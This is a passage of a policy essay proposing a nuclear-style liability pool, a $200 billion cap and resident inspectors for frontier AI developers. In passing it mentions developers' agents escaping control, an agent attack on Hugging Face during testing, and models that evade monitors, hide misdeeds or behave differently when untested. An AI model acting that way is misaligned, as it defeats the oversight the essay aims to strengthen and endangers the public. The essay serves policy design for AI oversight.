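The shortage of cover does not prove that AI is uninsurable. Trout points out that insurers also avoided nuclear power at first, and terrorism after the September 11 attacks, but studied both risks carefully once governments had pressed them to offer cover. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) argues that safety could improve even if insurers withdraw from AI, since companies might adopt stricter standards to get insurance back.

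For the nuclear arrangement to work, insurers have to be able to tell when an AI system is safer. Some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the buyer can't explain. Frontier developers change their models often. Anthropic also concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

Insurance could also discourage honest reporting. David Sacks, a member of the new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers might deny executives liability cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the White House Accord. This would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to keep it out of the records. An inspector who could talk privately with staff would make hiding it riskier.

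### Could five developers share a $200 billion bill?

Private insurers could not cover a $200 billion accident alone. By Trout's figures, that is almost a fifth of the $1.1 trillion surplus that supports all American property and casualty insurance. Nuclear power relies instead on a pool of operators, who owe up to $165.9 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. If five AI developers split a $200 billion liability equally, each would owe $40 billion, about 240 times the maximum owed per reactor.

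With only five members in the pool, each developer would have much more reason than a reactor owner to care about the others' safety. If each developer had a one in 20,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the pool, eliminating the risk at the other four would be worth $8 million a year to each, compared with about $780,000 for the owner of one reactor. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would be worth $160 million a year to each developer, enough to pay for serious mutual inspection.

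A developer would also keep more of the benefit of its own precautions than a reactor owner does. It would bear a fifth of the cost, compared with about a hundredth for the owner of a single reactor, so halving a 0.1% risk would save the developer $20 million a year in expected payments to the pool.

But AI developers compete more directly than nuclear utilities did when they set up INPO, their joint inspection body. A utility could let an engineer from another utility study its maintenance without fear of losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn things that OpenAI could use. Developers would probably have to hire neutral inspectors, and would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that made INPO effective.

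Anthropic could afford $40 billion today. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sales brought the company about $105 billion more before fees. OpenAI would find the payment harder. Its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $50 billion by October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so $40 billion would be nearly ten months of revenue. Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI to draw on.

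However, developers would have to pay after an accident that had hurt all of them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic telling investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within a year. If the rest were spread evenly over the following nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year, but its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It therefore needs to keep growing just to pay its suppliers, and a disaster could stop that growth.

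Anthropic could raise the $40 billion by selling shares. At its market value of about $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading, it would have to issue new shares equal to 3% of those outstanding. If an accident cut that value by 80%, the figure would rise to 15%. The government might also suspend similar models while it investigated. A three-month suspension would cost Anthropic about $17 billion in revenue just as the government was asking it for $40 billion.

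Paying in installments would help developers. If they had as long to pay as nuclear operators do, each would owe about $6 billion a year for almost seven years. Victims would then receive only $30 billion in the first year unless the government advanced the rest, in which case taxpayers would lose money if a developer later defaulted.

The AI pool is also fragile because it has so few members. The nuclear pool would lose about 1% of its money if the owner of a single reactor couldn't pay, and about 21% if a company with 20 reactors couldn't. The AI pool would lose 20% if any one developer went bankrupt, and the other four would each have to pay another $50 billion to make up the difference.

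### Which accidents would count, and who caused them?

Radiation escapes from a known site run by a licensed operator. The closest AI equivalent is an accident during a developer's own testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI ran the agents and had the transcripts. Other kinds of harm may involve several companies:

| How the harm happens | Likely evidence | Who should pay victims first |
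|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agents escape its control | The developer's records | The developer |
| A thief copies a model's weights and uses them | Security records, but perhaps none of the attack itself | The developer, if weak security made the theft possible |
| A customer uses a hosted model in an attack | The developer's records of the account | The developer, which could then sue the customer |
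| Another company modifies freely released weights | Whatever that company kept | That company, unless the original developer ignored an obvious danger |

Making the developer pay first would spare victims a long dispute over who was responsible. It would also make customers less careful, unless the developer could recover the money from those who behaved recklessly. The third row is the most debatable, since a customer who intends harm may be much more to blame than the developer. But developers can see patterns across millions of users, and a criminal is unlikely to have $1 billion to compensate victims.

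Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference, and civil courts usually require them to show that this is more likely than not. Suppose a model gave a terrorist advice that raised the chance of a successful attack from 4% to 5%, and the attack succeeded. The chance that the advice was decisive is then 20%, so the victims would collect nothing. If the advice had raised the chance of success to 10%, the chance that it was decisive would be 60%, and the developer might owe full damages.

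A law could soften this by making the developer pay for the damage in proportion to the probability that its model was decisive, which would be 20% in the first case. It could also have courts presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer showed otherwise, as in proposals Tran describes. The blogger Aashish Reddy recommends combining such presumptions with transparency rules, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

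Causation might be easier to prove in some AI cases than in nuclear ones. About 2,000 people lost their Three Mile Island claims because they could not show a high enough dose, even though the source of the radiation was known. An AI developer's records may contain every word that passed between a model and an attacker. But there may be no records if the developer deleted them or the model ran on someone else's computers. An inspector could at least check that developers were keeping records.

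This scheme would be a poor fit for harms that many companies cause gradually, such as the spread of false information. Trout acknowledges that liability insurance always has trouble with diffuse harms that no one can trace to a particular company. A cap on liability for sudden, large accidents could leave these harms to other laws.

### What an inspector could check today

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant compares what he or she sees with the plant's license and the technical limits it sets. AI developers have no such license, but they do have security controls, systems that monitor their agents, and safety frameworks they wrote themselves. An inspector could start with those:

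| Subject | What an inspector could verify now | What has no agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can copy a model's weights, and whether anyone else has opened them | How skilled an attacker the controls would stop |
| Monitoring of internal agents | What share of their activity the monitors cover, and how quickly staff respond to alarms | How much deliberate misbehavior the monitors miss |
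| The company's safety framework | Whether staff ran the promised tests, and whether managers waived any | Whether passing those tests makes a model safe enough |
| The model's behavior | Whether staff tested the same version that they released | Whether the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested |

An inspector at an AI developer would have an advantage over a reactor inspector in some of this work. A reactor inspector can watch only a sample of the maintenance, while software could check every attempt to open the model weights against the list of authorized employees.

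Inspectors could only roughly estimate how much misbehavior an AI company's monitors miss. Suppose the monitors cover 95% of what the company's agents do, which inspectors can confirm from records, and catch 40 of 50 misdeeds that inspectors plant as a test. The test suggests that the monitors notice 80% of the misbehavior they cover, but with only 50 attempts the true figure could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. Including the activity they don't cover, the monitors would miss about 15% to 36% of misdeeds, and nobody has established what rate is acceptable. This estimate would be too low if a model hid its real misdeeds better than the inspectors hid the planted ones.

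Company safety frameworks are a weak substitute for a license because a developer can usually rewrite its own framework, while a reactor operator needs the NRC's approval to change its license limits. If an inspector enforced only the current version of a framework, the company would have a reason to promise less. Congress could require developers to get approval before weakening their commitments, though that might discourage them from making ambitious ones.

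Inspectors can also check that procedures are followed and still miss dangers. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear oversight before Fukushima, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". AI inspectors could make the same mistake if their checklist covered only things that are easy to measure. They would need time to investigate anything that looked wrong, which the first American resident inspectors often lacked.

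Reactors also change much more slowly than AI models. Reddy argues that inspectors and insurers should therefore assess the whole company, including its management and safeguards, rather than one model at a time. The way a company handles alarms may stay the same through several generations of models. But a procedure that worked for one model may fail for a more capable one, so inspectors would still need to repeat some tests after each major change.

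### Staff, secrecy and speed

With 20 people at each of five developers, the government would need 100 inspectors. Even at $1 million per person in pay and support, they would cost $100 million a year. If developers covered this through equal fees, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.03% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. Recruiting the inspectors would be harder than funding them, and Congress would probably have to exempt them from normal federal pay limits.

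Twenty people could not follow everything in a company the size of Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. The NRC keeps some inspectors at a site for years and moves specialists between sites. AI inspectors would need a similar arrangement, with specialists in biology, computer security or model behavior moving between companies. Training would be a problem. Most new NRC inspectors needed 18 to 24 months before leading a site, and an AI inspector's technical knowledge could be out of date by then. Short postings of staff from research groups such as METR would help.

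The need for secrecy is one of the better reasons to put inspectors on site. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Storing several companies' weights in one place would attract thieves. Inspectors on site could examine the weights without moving them.

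Inspectors would also learn things that affect share prices. Anthropic is now a public company, and an inspector who knew that its next model had failed a safety test could profit by selling shares before the public found out. The government would have to forbid inspectors and their immediate families from trading shares in AI companies and their main suppliers.

### A design in which the cap comes last

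One possible law would cover any company that trains models above a capability level set by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. About five developers currently meet that description. The law would apply to sudden accidents that cause at least $1 billion of damage, and ordinary tort law would govern everything smaller. An independent panel would have 30 days to decide whether an accident qualified, and victims could appeal to a court.

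The cap would be $200 billion per accident, but the responsible developer would pay much more than the others:

| Source of money | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Insurance from a mutual that the developers own together | $2 billion |
| The responsible developer | $100 billion |
| The other four developers, at $24.5 billion each, in installments | $98 billion |
| Total | $200 billion |

The government would advance the installments so that victims did not have to wait. Congress would also have to decide, before any accident, how much of the damage above $200 billion to compensate. A developer that could not show it could pay its $100 billion would owe the government a yearly fee for guaranteeing the difference. The fee should depend on inspectors' findings, because a flat fee would repeat the mistake of the 1957 nuclear indemnity.

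The unequal shares are meant to preserve some of the developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose again that a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and could pay $300 billion, and that a safety measure would halve the risk:

| Arrangement | Yearly value of the measure to the developer |
|---|---|
| No cap | $150 million |
| $200 billion cap, five equal shares | $20 million |
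| $200 billion cap, with the shares proposed here | About $51 million |

The measure is worth $500 million a year to society. Even without a cap, inspectors would have to require it if it cost between $150 million and $500 million, because the developer would not buy it voluntarily. Under the proposed cap, inspectors would also have to require measures costing between $51 million and $150 million. If they didn't know which of these measures worked, the cap would make an accident more likely.

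Inspectors would have the right to enter a developer's premises at any time, see live systems and records, run tests, and talk privately with anyone who works there. They could order the developer to fix a specific problem. With a senior official's agreement, they could also halt a training run or a release for 72 hours, and the agency would need a court order to extend the halt. They would not approve routine decisions, so the developer would remain responsible for safety.

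A developer would lose the cap for an accident if it had misled inspectors, refused them access or ignored an order to fix a problem that contributed to the accident. It would then also owe all damage above $200 billion, and victims could still draw on the fund. Nuclear law has no such rule, so an operator that deceived the NRC, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse, would still have its liability capped. These conditions are easier to apply than a test of gross negligence because the inspectors' records would show whether the developer had complied. Contractors in the 1980s said courts could not judge gross negligence reliably.

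The law would introduce these measures in stages:

1. In the first year, inspectors would arrive and developers would have to report incidents and keep records. Liability would stay uncapped.
2. By the third year, the agency would publish standards based on what inspectors had learned, and developers would have to join the mutual and the pool.
3. From the fifth year, a developer that met the standards could receive the cap. It would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

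If the cap came first instead, developers would have less reason to be careful before anyone could require them to be. If the safety measure cost $100 million a year, the developer in the example would buy it without a cap, but not with the proposed cap and no inspectors. Society would then lose a net benefit of $400 million a year. Across five such developers, a four-year delay before effective inspection would cost society $8 billion in expected harm, net of what the developers saved. Nuclear power had a cap for about twenty years before resident inspectors arrived. The order would matter less for a developer that expected victims never to prove their claims, since it would not buy the measure with or without a cap.

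Starting with inspection would also let the government build its own expertise. Trout recognizes that a strong private insurer could discourage public agencies from doing so, though he notes that private and public oversight sometimes support each other. An agency with several years of experience would be better able to judge whether the mutual's standards were too lenient.

Developers might fear that Congress would impose the inspections and never grant the cap. Putting all three stages in one law, and stating the conditions for the cap in advance, would make the promise of a cap more credible. The law could also suspend the cap for future accidents whenever the number of inspectors fell below a stated minimum, which would give developers a reason to lobby for enough inspectors. Nuclear operators have no such reason, because their cap stays in place however much the NRC cuts inspections.

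By the fifth year, however, Congress might reasonably question whether to grant the cap at all. If developers had kept training models with inspectors present and liability uncapped, the industry would no longer need the cap to keep going. The four developers not at fault would have a better claim to protection, since none of them could safely promise to pay an unlimited amount for a rival's mistake. Congress could limit their contributions to $24.5 billion each without limiting what the responsible developer owed.
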